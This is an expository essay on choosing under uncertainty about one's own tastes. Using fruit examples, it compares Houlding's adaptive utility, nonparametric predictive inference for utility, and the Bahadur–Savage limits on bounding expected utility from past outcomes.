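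Houlding's proof treats the utility numbers as prizes. Eating a banana becomes a gamble that gives 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.1 with probability 0.6. The ordinary expected utility theorem then applies to these gambles. Since a larger number is always better and the numbers are already on a common scale, each number can serve as its own utility, and the gamble's utility is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

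The theorem specifies how the person should use a list of utility functions, a probability for each and a common scale, but it does not supply any of these. It also relies twice on the condition that the person can compare any two options, even novel ones.

### Putting different tastes on one scale

The common scale is a problem because each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Houlding illustrates this with two decisions and two equally likely states of mind. Multiplying every number in one function by 3 does not change the preferences it describes, but it reverses the choice.

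| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility in state of mind A | 2 | 4 |
| Utility in state of mind B | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 |
| Utility in B, multiplied by 3 | 3 | 0 |
| New average | 2.5 | 2 |

The same thing can happen to the shopper. If they dislike bananas, an apple is worth 0.5 and a banana 0.1. Multiplying both by 3 gives 1.5 and 0.3, which represent the same preference. But two days of apples now average 2.2, while trying the banana first averages 1.8, so the shopper should never try it. The earlier advice depended on an apple being worth the same to the shopper whether or not they turn out to like bananas.

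Boutilier (2003) examined when such averages make sense. As Houlding describes it, his solution requires every possible utility function to have the same best and worst outcomes. If the shopper's favourite curry is the best food in every state of mind and burnt toast is the worst, each function can give the curry 1 and the toast 0. The reference lotteries used to measure the utilities of apples and bananas then have the same prizes under every function.

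Boutilier's condition is far too strict for novel outcomes. A banana could not be the shopper's new favourite in one state of mind and a disappointment in another, because the favourite has to be the same in both. If the shared best outcome is familiar, the condition again caps utility at that of the best past outcome.

Houlding weakens the condition by ranking pairs of an outcome and a state of mind. For the shopper, the best pair is eating a banana as someone who likes bananas, which gets a utility of 1, and the worst is eating one as someone who dislikes them, which gets 0. For each state of mind, the shopper then places its best and worst outcomes on this scale by comparing them with a lottery between the two extreme pairs. If an apple seems exactly as good as an even chance of the best or worst pair, its utility is 0.5. The shopper has to make these comparisons once as someone who likes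 bananas and once as someone who dislikes them.

Nobody can play such a lottery, because no lottery can determine a person's tastes. Houlding replies that standard theory also relies on hypothetical choices. But he concedes that a person who could compare every pair this way would lose a main reason for using adaptive utility, since they would again be assuming they fully knew their preferences. He therefore recommends starting from utility functions the person already finds plausible and using the lotteries only to set the scales of those functions.

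The fixed points do not have to be the best and worst outcomes. If the curry is worth 1 and the toast 0 in every state of mind, a mangosteen can be worth 4 in one state and −3 in another, and the two values are still on the same scale. The person must then assume that discovering a love of mangosteens would tell them nothing new about how good the curry is. That assumption could be wrong, but it allows for a new best outcome.

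### Trial aversion

Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, describe trial aversion as a dislike of choosing things whose utility is very uncertain. In Houlding's definition, a person is trial averse towards an outcome r if

u(r | E[θ]) > E[u(r | θ)].

The left side is what r would be worth if θ had its average value, and the right side is the adaptive utility of r. If the two are equal, the person is trial neutral, and if the right side is larger, they are trial seeking. The degree of trial aversion is the negative of the second derivative of u with respect to θ, divided by the first derivative. Economists use the same formula to measure risk aversion, with money in place of θ.

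Suppose an apple is worth 1 and θ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If a banana is worth θ − 1, its possible values are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. This is also the banana's worth when θ is 2, so the person is trial neutral. If a banana is worth 1 + ln(θ/2), its possible values are about 0.31, 1 and 1.41, which average only 0.90, so the person is trial averse and should take the apple.

This definition is flawed because it depends on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which are only arbitrary labels for states of mind. The analyst could just as well label each state by ln(θ/2), which gives about −0.69, 0 and 0.41. The average label is then −0.10, where a banana is worth 0.90, the same as its adaptive utility. The person now counts as trial neutral, although their tastes, beliefs and choices have not changed. Risk aversion about money does not have this problem because amounts of money are not arbitrary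 labels.

Adaptive utility also does not include any dislike of uncertainty about utility itself. A fruit that is certainly worth 0.5 and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 have the same adaptive utility. If the person will choose again, they should even try the uncertain one first.

### Learning about detergent

Studies of shopping provide some evidence that people learn this way. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, analysed purchases of liquid laundry detergent in the United States. According to Houlding, they had three years of daily records from 3,000 households in two test markets.

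The shoppers in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* do not know exactly how good each brand is. Using a detergent and seeing advertisements give them noisy signals, and they update their expectations by Bayes' rule. For instance, a single wash may not reveal whether a detergent fades colours. In one version of the model, shoppers buy whatever seems best at the moment, while in the other they also consider that buying an unfamiliar brand now could help them choose better later. Erdem and Keane had to use simulation and approximation to estimate the models.

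Houlding reports that the forward-looking version described the purchases slightly better. *Learning Models*, a later survey that Erdem and Keane co-wrote, adds that the learning model fitted the data better than the usual equations, which describe buying patterns without modelling how shoppers learn. Erdem and Keane also estimated that shoppers dislike uncertainty about a brand's qualities. This discourages them from buying unfamiliar brands, an effect Houlding would call trial aversion.

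The study supports the idea that people learn by trying things, but it is weaker evidence about unknown tastes. Its shoppers are unsure how well a detergent cleans, but they know how much they value clean clothes. Houlding notes this difference both here and in Crawford and Shum's 2005 study of anti-ulcer drugs, where the unknowns are how well each drug cures patients and relieves their symptoms. The small advantage of the forward-looking version is also weak evidence that shoppers plan their experiments. Detergent is also a familiar product, and a new brand is unlikely to be far better or worse than every earlier one.

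### Changing a utility instead of learning it

Cyert and DeGroot used adaptive utility to explain fashions, suggesting that people abandon a product when they revise their beliefs about how much they like it. Houlding thinks it more likely that their tastes change. He also doubts an example in which a homeowner receives an offer at the asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. In his view, the owner learns nothing about their own preferences from the offer alone.

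In 1984, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod proposed an alternative in which changing one's utility can make up for false beliefs. In their example, a factory manager divides a fixed number of hours between production and maintenance. With x hours of production, output is 100x − x² − 1,000, with the 1,000 lost to thieves. The manager does not know about the thieves and blames the shortfall on production work, so reduces x from its best value of 50. Output falls from 1,500 and settles at about 1,310.

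Cohen and Axelrod's manager can also come to value production work for its own sake. Each time the manager cuts production hours and output is again lower than expected, this liking grows a little and pushes the hours back up. Output then settles at about 1,340. The improvement is small, and the manager never learns about the thieves. Ozbek (2023) also models a person who can adapt their own utility, and finds that under a wide range of conditions, such a person makes less effort when they receive a larger transfer.

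We can judge whether the change was an improvement by the factory's output, which is a standard separate from the manager's new liking for production work. A person eating their first mangosteen has no such standard. If they could decide to like it, they would learn nothing about what it had been worth to them before.

### Nothing outside the list can be learned

The most serious limit of adaptive utility is that the person must specify the possible utility functions before they learn anything. Suppose the shopper has listed 0.9 and 0.1 as the possible values of a banana, but it is worth 4 to them. If they can feel its exact worth, Bayes' rule breaks down as it did under the cap, because they gave a value of 4 zero probability.

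Noisy impressions lead to a worse result, because the rule still gives an answer, but the wrong one. Suppose the shopper's impressions follow a normal curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 1. An impression of 4 is very unlikely if a banana is worth 0.9, but even less likely if a banana is worth 0.1. It therefore raises the probability of 0.9 from 40 percent to about 92 percent, and a second impression of 4 raises it above 99 percent. The shopper becomes almost certain of a value less than a quarter of the true one. They would then refuse to swap an apple for a 25 percent chance of a banana and a 75 percent chance of something worth 0, because they would value that gamble at about 0.23 when it is worth 1.

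A sensible shopper would notice that 4 is far from both values and write a new list. But adaptive utility has no rule for writing one, or for deciding how much probability to move to the new entries.

Houlding's way of fixing the scale also requires the person to name the best and worst pairs in advance, and every other utility must lie between them. Using two familiar foods as fixed points removes this requirement, but the person still needs the list of possible functions.

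Replacing the list with a smooth curve that has no upper end only partly solves the problem. A normal curve with the same average and spread as the shopper's beliefs about the banana allows any value, but it puts the chance of a value above 3.4 at less than one in a trillion. That is the level at which a 10 percent chance of a wonderful mangosteen became worth taking. A curve with the same average and spread but a thicker upper end could make such values far more likely. The shopper cannot learn from their experience with apples which curve to use, so the expected utility of a very good outcome depends largely on a shape they chose before tasting anything.

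### The work involved

The method is demanding even for modest outcomes. With ten states of mind, Houlding's scaling method can require a person to make 20 comparisons with lotteries that nobody can play. The person must then give each state of mind a probability and say how likely each possible experience would be in each of them. Houlding found no published advice on how someone who is unsure of their own preferences should do this. In their talk a year later, Houlding and Coolen still listed as unresolved where the initial probabilities come from, how to connect them to evidence, and what counts as evidence about utility. They suggested NPUI, which does not use a list of utility functions, as a possible answer.

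The calculations also grow quickly, because to find the best first choice, the person must find the best last choice for every possible history and then work backwards. Houlding and Coolen (2007), in *Sequential adaptive utility decision making for system failure correction*, applied the theory to problems where the decision maker doesn't know how bad a system failure would be. In an example from Houlding's thesis, a company tests a system that can fail in two ways, and at each of three dates it can pay to fix one of them permanently. A failure during testing can be good news, because the company may learn that this kind of failure hardly matters to it. But even with only three decisions, there can be 10,000 possible histories of failures by the time of the third.

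Houlding concluded in 2008 that, in all but trivial problems, the difficulty of applying the theory outweighed the benefit of leaving preferences uncertain. In *A conjugate class of utility functions for sequential decision problems*, Houlding, Coolen and Bolger (2015) tried to reduce the calculations by using utility functions that combine easily with common probability distributions. An early version in the thesis uses polynomials, which are sums of powers, together with normal curves. If beliefs about θ follow a normal curve with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the average of θ² is 0.5² + 0.04 = 0.29. Higher powers have similar formulas, so each backward step turns one polynomial into another and the person never has to solve a difficult integral.

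Many plausible utility functions, including the logarithm that economists often use for money, are not polynomials. Houlding suggests replacing them with polynomial approximations called Taylor polynomials, which are accurate near a chosen point but can be badly wrong far from it. For example, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2 near x = 0, and at x = 0.1 both are about 0.095. At x = 3 the true value is about 1.39 but the approximation gives −1.5, so an outcome much better than the starting point looks worse than no gain. Adding the next term, x³/3, changes −1.5 to 7.5, and further terms make the error even larger.

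## Predicting a new outcome's utility from ranks

Unlike adaptive utility, NPUI doesn't require a list of possible utility functions. It predicts a mangosteen's utility from the five utilities the person already knows (0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7) and one assumption about where a sixth might rank among them.

### Equal chances for every gap

Bruce Hill proposed the assumption in 1968 and called it A(n), where n is the number of known values. Five known values divide the number line into six gaps: one below 0.3, four between neighbouring fruits, and one above 0.7. Under A(5), the next value has a 1/6 chance of falling in each gap. In general, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling in each of the n + 1 gaps. *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism* (Coolen, 2005) uses a definition from Hill's later work that also requires the values to be exchangeable and rules out ties.

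Exchangeability guarantees the sixth fruit a 1/6 chance of each rank before the person knows the other five utilities, but not after. A(n) is the further assumption that the chances stay the same once the person knows them.

A narrow gap can hold as much probability as a wide one, because values tend to lie close together where they are common. This is why the gap from 0.3 to 0.35 can have the same chance as the gap from 0.5 to 0.7, which is four times as wide. *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2026) gives the standard result behind this. If the values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each gap contains 1/(n + 1) of the probability on average, whatever the shape of the distribution.

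If the utilities of fruits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, five draws leave on average one sixth of the range above the best. But these five fruits leave 0.3 of it, so someone who knew about the even spread would put the chance of a new favourite at 30 percent rather than 1/6. A(n) is for people who lack this knowledge or want to see what follows without it.

A(n) doesn't specify where in a gap the new value will fall, so it often gives a range of probabilities. For example, the chance that a mangosteen is worth more than 0.45 is at least 2/6, because two gaps lie entirely above 0.45, and at most 3/6, because the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 lies partly above it. Statisticians call these bounds the lower and upper probability, and they call the methods that use them with A(n) nonparametric predictive inference. Durham University's *Nonparametric Predictive Inference* suggests that A(n) attracted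 little attention because it supports so few conclusions for anyone who wants a single probability for every event.

Hill wrote, in a passage that Coolen quotes, that A(n) might be "the fundamental solution to the problem of induction", the problem of how past cases can justify beliefs about new ones. Augustin and Coolen (2004) proved in *Nonparametric predictive inference and interval probability* that the bounds are coherent, which means that no set of bets offered at one time can guarantee a loss to a person who bets according to them.

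### From chances to expected utility

In Hill's version, the lowest gap extends down to minus infinity and the highest up to infinity. NPUI bounds both gaps by assuming that every utility lies between 0 and 1, so the lowest gap runs from 0 to 0.3 and the highest from 0.7 to 1.

To find the lowest expected utility consistent with these chances, place the mangosteen at the bottom of each gap and take the average:

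lower expected utility = (0 + 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7)/6 = 2.25/6 = 0.375.

To find the highest, place it at the top of each gap:

upper expected utility = (0.3 + 0.35 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 1)/6 = 3.25/6 ≈ 0.542.

For n known utilities u₁, ..., uₙ, Houlding and Coolen give the general formulas:

lower expected utility = (u₁ + ... + uₙ)/(n + 1)

upper expected utility = (u₁ + ... + uₙ + 1)/(n + 1).

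Every known utility is the top of one gap and the bottom of the next, so it appears in both sums. The only difference is that the first sum includes the 0 at the bottom of the scale and the second includes the 1 at the top. The two expected utilities therefore differ by 1/(n + 1), whatever the known utilities are. Houlding used ten fruits when he first sketched the idea in 2008, so the difference there would be 1/11.

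The lower formula gives the average utility of the known fruits and one imaginary fruit worth 0. The upper formula gives the same average, but with the imaginary fruit worth 1. As the person tries more fruits, the imaginary one has less influence, and both results approach the average for the known fruits alone.

For a single choice, the person should prefer a mangosteen to the fruits worth 0.3 and 0.35, because even its lower figure is above those values. They should prefer the 0.7 fruit to a mangosteen, because even the mangosteen's upper figure is below 0.7. The fruits worth 0.4 and 0.5 lie between the two figures, so NPUI doesn't determine whether to prefer them to a mangosteen. Coolen defends this indecision. He would rather show every choice that is reasonable given the evidence than present one as optimal based on hidden assumptions.

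Further assuming that the probability is spread evenly within each gap would remove the indecision. Bissiri and colleagues make this assumption, though they do not apply it to utility. The mangosteen's expected utility would then be about 0.458, halfway between the two figures, so the person should prefer it to the 0.4 fruit but not to the 0.5 fruit.

### Learning from the first taste

Suppose the person eats a mangosteen and finds out exactly what it is worth. They now know six utilities, and seven gaps remain for the dragon fruit, the other fruit they have never tried. Houlding and Coolen's rule for updating is

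new expected utility = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × old expected utility + 1/(n + 2) × the utility just learned.

The rule applies to both figures. With five fruits known beforehand, the old figure has a weight of 6/7 and the mangosteen 1/7.

| Worth of the mangosteen | Lower figure for the dragon fruit | Upper figure for the dragon fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.336 | 0.479 |
| 0.45 | 0.386 | 0.529 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.593 |

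A good mangosteen raises both the lower and upper figures for the dragon fruit, and a bad one lowers both. A mangosteen worth 0.45 raises the lower figure and reduces the upper one, because it falls between their previous values of 0.375 and 0.542. In all three cases, the gap between the figures narrows from 1/6 to 1/7.

This is far easier than updating beliefs about a state of mind. But the person has to know exactly how much they liked the mangosteen, so the method as it stands doesn't cover cases like the shopper with a cold who misjudges a first banana.

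To plan ahead, the person must also know what they would conclude from a mangosteen they have not yet eaten. Houlding and Coolen give formulas for the case where the person knows only which gap the mangosteen's utility falls in. If its utility is between 0.5 and 0.7, the lower figure for the dragon fruit is (2.25 + 0.5)/7 ≈ 0.393 and the upper is (3.25 + 0.7)/7 ≈ 0.564. The six possible lower figures average 0.375 and the six upper figures average 0.542, which match the old estimates, as in adaptive utility.

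### Three choices under two extreme attitudes

Houlding and Coolen apply these formulas to a person who will choose a fruit three times. Each time, the options are both new fruits and one of the five familiar ones. A plan that involves a new fruit has a range of expected utilities, so the person also needs a rule for comparing ranges.

The extreme pessimist picks the plan with the highest lower expected utility and assumes that a new fruit will be worth the bottom of whichever gap it falls in. The extreme optimist picks the plan with the highest upper expected utility and assumes that the fruit will be worth the top of its gap. Both treat the gaps as equally likely, so even the pessimist gives a new fruit a one in six chance of becoming the favourite.

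The table gives the results from the 2009 talk, together with the total from eating the familiar fruit three times.

| Worth of the familiar fruit | Familiar fruit three times | Pessimist's best plan (lower figure) | Optimist's best plan (upper figure) | Who tries a new fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.298 | 1.817 | Both |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.305 | 1.819 | Both |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.323 | 1.826 | Both |
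| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.500 | 1.855 | Only the optimist |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.100 | 2.100 | Neither |

When the familiar fruit is worth 0.3 or 0.35, both people would try a new fruit even with only one choice. At 0.4, the pessimist would refuse it if choosing only once, because they value a new fruit at 0.375. But with three choices, the first taste is worth only 0.025 less than the familiar fruit on average, and it may reveal something worth eating twice more. The new fruit counts as 0.5 in one of the six gaps and 0.7 in another. Eating it twice more in those cases adds 2 × (0.1 + 0.3)/6 ≈ 0.133 on average, which brings the total to about 1.308. In some cases the pessimist should try the second new fruit after a disappointing first one, which raises the total to 1.323.

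When the familiar fruit is worth 0.5, tasting a new one lowers the pessimist's expected utility by 0.125 on the first day. The pessimist counts a new fruit between 0.5 and 0.7 as only 0.5, so it is no improvement. Only a new favourite helps. It counts as 0.7, which adds 2 × 0.2/6 ≈ 0.067. The best plan that includes a new fruit is therefore worth 1.442, less than the 1.5 from the familiar one. The optimist tries a new fruit because its upper expected utility on the first day, 0.542, is higher than 0.5. But the optimist gives up a certain 1.5 for a plan whose lower expected utility is only 1.367.

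If the current favourite has utility 0.7, the optimist expects to lose about 0.158 on the first taste of a new fruit. A new favourite counts as 1, so the chance of finding one adds 2 × 0.3/6 = 0.1 over the two remaining days. Trying a new fruit is worth about 2.042 in total, compared with 2.1 for eating the favourite on all three days, so the optimist stays with the favourite.

With five choices instead of three, the optimist would have four days to benefit from a discovery and should try a new fruit even when the old favourite is worth 0.7. The pessimist should never try one, however long the series. They give a new favourite a 1/6 chance but value it at 0.7, the same as the old one, as if utility were capped at the best past outcome. No discovery could therefore make up for the expected loss from trying a new fruit.

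### Moving the ends of the scale

The limits of 0 and 1 come from neither the five fruits nor A(n). Suppose the known utilities stay where they are, but the lowest possible utility is L and the highest is M. Only the two end gaps change:

lower expected utility = (2.25 + L)/6

upper expected utility = (2.25 + M)/6.

The two figures are now (M − L)/6 apart.

| Lowest and highest possible utility | Lower figure | Upper figure |
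|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.375 | 0.542 |
| −1 and 2 | 0.208 | 0.708 |
| −10 and 10 | −1.29 | 2.04 |
| −100 and 100 | −16.29 | 17.04 |

In a single choice, the optimist should give up the best familiar fruit, at 0.7, for a new one if M is above 1.95, because the upper figure is then above 0.7. The pessimist should choose even the worst familiar fruit, at 0.3, over a new one if L is below −0.45, because the lower figure is then below 0.3. Once both limits have moved this far, the five tastings no longer affect either person's decision to try a new fruit.

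These limits are not extreme. The known utilities span 0.4. The ceiling of 1.95 is about three times that distance above the best fruit, and the floor of −0.45 is less than twice that distance below the worst. Many foods might be that much better or worse than five ordinary fruits.

The three-choice results are even more fragile. With the 0.7 fruit available, trying one new fruit and repeating it if it is a new favourite gives the optimist

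(2.25 + M)/6 + 2 × (3.5 + M)/6.

This is more than 2.1 if M is above about 1.12, so raising the ceiling from 1 to just over that is enough to change the optimist's last row in the table from "stay" to "try". The pessimist with the 0.4 fruit should stop trying new fruits once L is below −0.65.

More experience reduces the influence of the limits, but slowly if they are far away. Suppose the known fruits average 0.45. The optimist needs to know only two fruits before preferring a certain 0.7 to something new if the ceiling is 1, but roughly 4,000 if the ceiling is 1,000.

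If the person sets no limits, as in Hill's own version of A(n), the lower figure is minus infinity and the upper figure is infinity. Each end gap still has a probability of 1/6, and a sixth of an infinite amount is infinite. A thousand more fruits would reduce the chance of each end gap to about 1 in 1,000 but leave both figures infinite. This problem is not unique to NPUI. Spreading the probability evenly within each gap does not help, because 1/6 cannot be spread evenly over an infinite gap.

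### Why a 0 to 1 scale does not settle it

Relabelling the true limits as 0 and 1 does not remove the problem. If the limits are −3 and 4, the two expected utilities are again 1/6 apart after relabelling, at about 0.411 and 0.577, but the five known fruits now lie between 0.471 and 0.529. The interval between the expected utilities contains all five known fruits and is almost three times as wide as the range they cover. The difference of 1/6 looked small on the first scale only because the known fruits were assumed to take up two fifths of that scale.

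It is unclear how the person could know that their worst fruit is worth 0.3 on a scale with fixed limits. Measuring it with a reference lottery requires one outcome worth 0 and another worth 1. If those are fruits the person has eaten, they should be on the list of known fruits, and the next fruit could be better or worse than both. If they are other foods, such as burnt toast and a favourite curry, a mangosteen could still be better than the curry. If they are the worst and best fruits possible, the person has probably never tasted them, so could hardly compare the familiar fruits with them.

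Limiting the scale to the best and worst familiar fruits instead would reproduce the cap. With L at 0.3 and M at 0.7, the expected utilities become 0.425 and about 0.492, which are closer together than before. Even the optimist would now reject a new fruit in a single choice between it and the 0.5 fruit. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the mangosteen must fall between the worst and best familiar fruits.

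The formulas show why Houlding and Coolen ended their talk with the question of scale, which they linked to the problem of induction. For ranks, Hill's claim about that problem can at least be argued, since A(n) gives a 1/6 chance that the mangosteen will be a new favourite. But the value of a new favourite enters the upper formula only through M, which the person has to supply.

Tasting a fruit whose value falls outside the limits does not determine M either. If the person set M at 1 and then found a mangosteen worth 4, they would have to raise M to at least 4. Values of 4 and 40 would both fit everything the person has tasted, but the upper figure for the dragon fruit is (2.25 + 4 + 4)/7 ≈ 1.46 with M at 4 and about 6.61 with M at 40.

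### Whether the new fruit belongs with the old ones

Even a person who somehow knew the right limits would need the new fruit to be exchangeable with the old ones. Coolen stresses that people should judge exchangeability after seeing the data. His example is a coin that lands heads on its first 416 spins and tails on the next 584. Someone who had assumed exchangeability at the start would be unwise to ignore this pattern when predicting the next spin.

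The same check works for fruit. Suppose the person ate the five fruits in descending order of utility: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. If the utilities were exchangeable, this order would have had only a 1 in 120 chance. The person should suspect that they chose the most promising fruits first, and doubt that the next one has a full 1/6 chance of being a new favourite. NPUI would give the same two figures for any order, because it uses only the sorted values.

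Sellers can also break the exchangeability assumption, because they decide which new things a buyer sees. Suppose an importer tastes three unfamiliar fruits, shares the buyer's tastes exactly, and stocks only the best of the three. If all eight fruits were exchangeable before the importer chose, the stocked fruit has a 3 in 8 chance of being better than all five familiar ones and a 1 in 56 chance of being worse than all of them.

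| | No selection | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new favourite | 1/6 | 3/8 |
| Chance of a new worst | 1/6 | 1/56 |
| Lower expected utility | 0.375 | 0.521 |
| Upper expected utility | 0.542 | 0.719 |

The optimist should now give up the 0.7 fruit even in a single choice, and the pessimist should give up the 0.5 fruit. The limits are still 0 and 1, and the person has tasted nothing new. Selection can also work in the other direction: a seller who wants to get rid of unpopular stock may put the worst of the three on the stall, and then the chance of a new favourite is only 1 in 56.

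Promotion makes this kind of selection likely. Houlding argues that marketing companies exist because many buyers are reluctant to try unfamiliar products, since otherwise telling buyers that a product existed would be enough. A company must choose which products to promote, and it is unlikely to choose at random. The buyer has to work out whether the company expects people to like the product or just needs to sell it, and may not be able to tell from the utilities of past purchases.

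A new option may also come from a different source. A person who knows five fruits has little reason to treat an unfamiliar cheese as the sixth item in the same series. Houlding and Coolen mention that one could assume exchangeability only within separate groups of outcomes, but they do not develop this idea for utility.

Coolen (2015), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference*, uses the birthweights of 12 boys and 12 girls to predict whether the next boy will be heavier than the next girl. The 12 known weights in each group divide the range of possible weights into 13 intervals, so the next boy and girl can fall in 13 × 13 = 169 equally likely pairs of intervals. In 86 of these pairs the boy must be heavier, and in 25 more he could be, depending on where in the intervals the two weights fall. The chance that the next boy is heavier is therefore between 86/169 and 111/169, or about 51 and 66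 percent.

For a person who has eaten only two cheeses, worth 0.2 and 0.9, a third cheese has a lower expected utility of 1.1/3 ≈ 0.367 and an upper one of 2.1/3 = 0.7. Separate groups avoid treating cheese as fruit, but each group contains less experience. The ceiling now has a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/6, so doubling it to 2 raises the upper expected utility to 1.03. If the person had never eaten any cheese, the formulas would give 0 and 1, the limits they started with.

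This problem is worse for more novel outcomes, because the person can reasonably group fewer past outcomes with them. The prediction then depends more on the limits the person chose.

### NPUI after 2012

NPUI seems to have had little influence. The research database EconPapers listed only six citations of Houlding and Coolen's 2012 article in March 2025, and by 2026 nobody appears to have extended the method or applied it to real choices. The 2015 article by Houlding and colleagues was about simplifying calculations, not NPUI. The June 2026 version of Coolen-Maturi's software package, *Nonparametric Predictive Inference*, has tools for comparing groups and selecting the best ones, but its description lists none for utility.

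Hill's assumption has done much better. Bissiri and colleagues connect it to conformal prediction, now a large area of statistics, and use it to simulate data not yet collected. Their procedure picks one of the gaps at random, draws a value evenly from it, adds that value to the data and repeats. After many rounds, the researcher can calculate an average or any other summary of the completed data set. Repeating the whole procedure many times shows how uncertain that summary is.

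They also assume that all the data lie between 0 and 1. This is harmless for a proportion, such as the share of patients who recover, because it cannot fall outside that range. For the mangosteen, the person would have to guess both limits before the first draw, and any simulated new favourite would lie between 0.7 and the guessed upper limit.

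## Why past utilities cannot bound the expected utility of the next outcome

NPUI needs a floor and a ceiling because the utilities of the five known fruits don't determine how far outside their range a mangosteen's could be. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no statistical method can work out those limits, or even the expected utility, from the known utilities unless the person assumes something more.

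### A rare outcome that the sample misses

The theorem concerns confidence intervals. A 95 percent confidence procedure turns a sample into a range that contains the true average at least 95 percent of the time. Here the sample is the five known utilities, and the true average is the expected utility of a new fruit. Suppose, as a favorable case for the procedure, that the utilities of all fruits, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution. The person doesn't know this distribution, so the procedure has to work for every distribution they haven't ruled out.

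Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) state the theorem's three conditions on these distributions in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*. Each distribution has a finite average, every number is the average of at least one of them, and a mixture of any two is also among them. Under these conditions, a procedure whose interval contains the true average at least 95 percent of the time must also contain every other number at least 95 percent of the time. The interval is then useless, because it has at least a 95 percent chance of containing a million, whatever the true average is.

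The proof uses an outcome so rare that the sample will almost surely miss it. The five fruits average 0.45. Suppose ordinary new fruits also average 0.45, but one new fruit in a hundred is worth 100. The true average is then 0.99 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.45, and the chance that five tastings include none of these rare fruits is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent.

| Hidden outcome | Chance that five tastings miss it | True average |
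|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100, worth 100 | 95.1% | 1.45 |
| 1 in 10,000, worth 10,000 | 99.95% | 1.45 |
| 1 in a million, worth a billion | 99.9995% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 100, worth −100 | 95.1% | −0.55 |
| 1 in a million, worth minus a billion | 99.9995% | about −1,000 |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short version of the argument. If one fruit in a million is worth a billion, the true average is about 1,000, and a valid interval must contain it at least 95 percent of the time. But five fruits from this distribution nearly always look like five ordinary fruits, so the interval must contain 1,000 almost as often when there is no hidden fruit. Making the hidden fruit rarer and more valuable shrinks the difference toward zero, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

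The best choice of fruit depends on which row of the table is true. With no hidden outcome, the person should keep their 0.7 favourite. If one fruit in a hundred is worth 100, they should give it up for a new one, even if they will choose only once. If one in a hundred is worth −100, they should prefer the worst familiar fruit to anything new. Five ordinary tastings are about equally likely in all three cases.

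Tasting more fruit makes finding any particular hidden outcome more likely, but a rarer one could still be missed. About 300 tastings would give a 95 percent chance of finding a one-in-a-hundred fruit, and the same chance of finding a one-in-ten-thousand fruit would take about 30,000. Deciding after each fruit whether to continue doesn't solve this problem. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the theorem for samples of any size, including those where the person chooses when to stop.

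The usual textbook method, Student's t, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.65 for the true average, based on the five fruits. But if one fruit in a hundred were worth 100, an interval computed this way would contain the true average only about 5 percent of the time, when the sample happened to include one of those valuable fruits.

Chen also notes that the same argument rules out calculating an upper bound on the highest possible value from past utilities. No such calculation can guarantee even a small fixed chance that its result exceeds the ceiling, whatever the distribution. So the person can't use the fruits they have eaten to estimate the ceiling that NPUI needs.

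The median utility, which half of all fruits exceed, is much easier to bound. The chance that all five fruits lie above it is 1/32, and the chance that all five lie below it is also 1/32. The range from the worst of the five to the best therefore has a 15 in 16 chance of containing the median, however extreme the rare fruits are. But expected utility is an average, and a rare outcome can change an average a lot while hardly changing the median.

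Someone can reasonably dismiss a fruit worth a billion as absurd and use a method that doesn't allow for it, but they must then say which values or distributions they are excluding and why. Different statistical methods exclude different ones.

### What a known range buys

The simplest exclusion is a limit at each end. If every utility lies between L and M, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of the sample average plus or minus

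(M − L) × √(ln 40 / 2n),

where n is the number of fruits. For five fruits the square root is about 0.61, so the margin is 0.61 times the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interval runs from −0.16 to 1.06, which is wider than the scale itself. The five tastings have added nothing to the limits.

Hoeffding's method is conservative. Gaffke proposed a better one in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that it works. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) found that Gaffke's method gave the shortest interval in every setting they simulated.

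To find the lower end, the person combines the five real fruits with an imaginary one worth L and takes many weighted averages of all six, drawing the weights at random so that every set that adds up to 1 is equally likely. The lower end is the value that 97.5 percent of these averages exceed. To find the upper end, they make the imaginary fruit worth M instead and take the value that only 2.5 percent of the averages exceed.

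These are the same imaginary fruits as in NPUI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random averages centre on 0.375 and 0.542, which are NPUI's lower and upper expected utilities. Gaffke's interval is wider because it allows for the possibility that the five fruits are an unlucky sample.

| Assumed limits | Hoeffding's margin around 0.45 | Gaffke's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
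| −1 and 2 | 1.82 | −0.31 to 1.26 |
| −10 and 10 | 12.1 | −5.0 to 5.4 |
| −100 and 100 | 121 | −52 to 52 |

Even with limits of 0 and 1, Gaffke's interval includes averages above 0.7, so the data can't show whether a new fruit is better on average than the favourite. With wide limits, the interval covers about half the assumed range, and the five utilities barely affect it. More tastings narrow both intervals. The number needed to reach a given margin with Hoeffding's interval grows with the square of the range. A margin of 0.1 takes about 185 fruits if the range is 1 and about 7.4 million if the range is 200. Gaffke's interval takes far fewer if the utilities vary little, because in large samples its width depends mainly on their spread rather than the assumed range.

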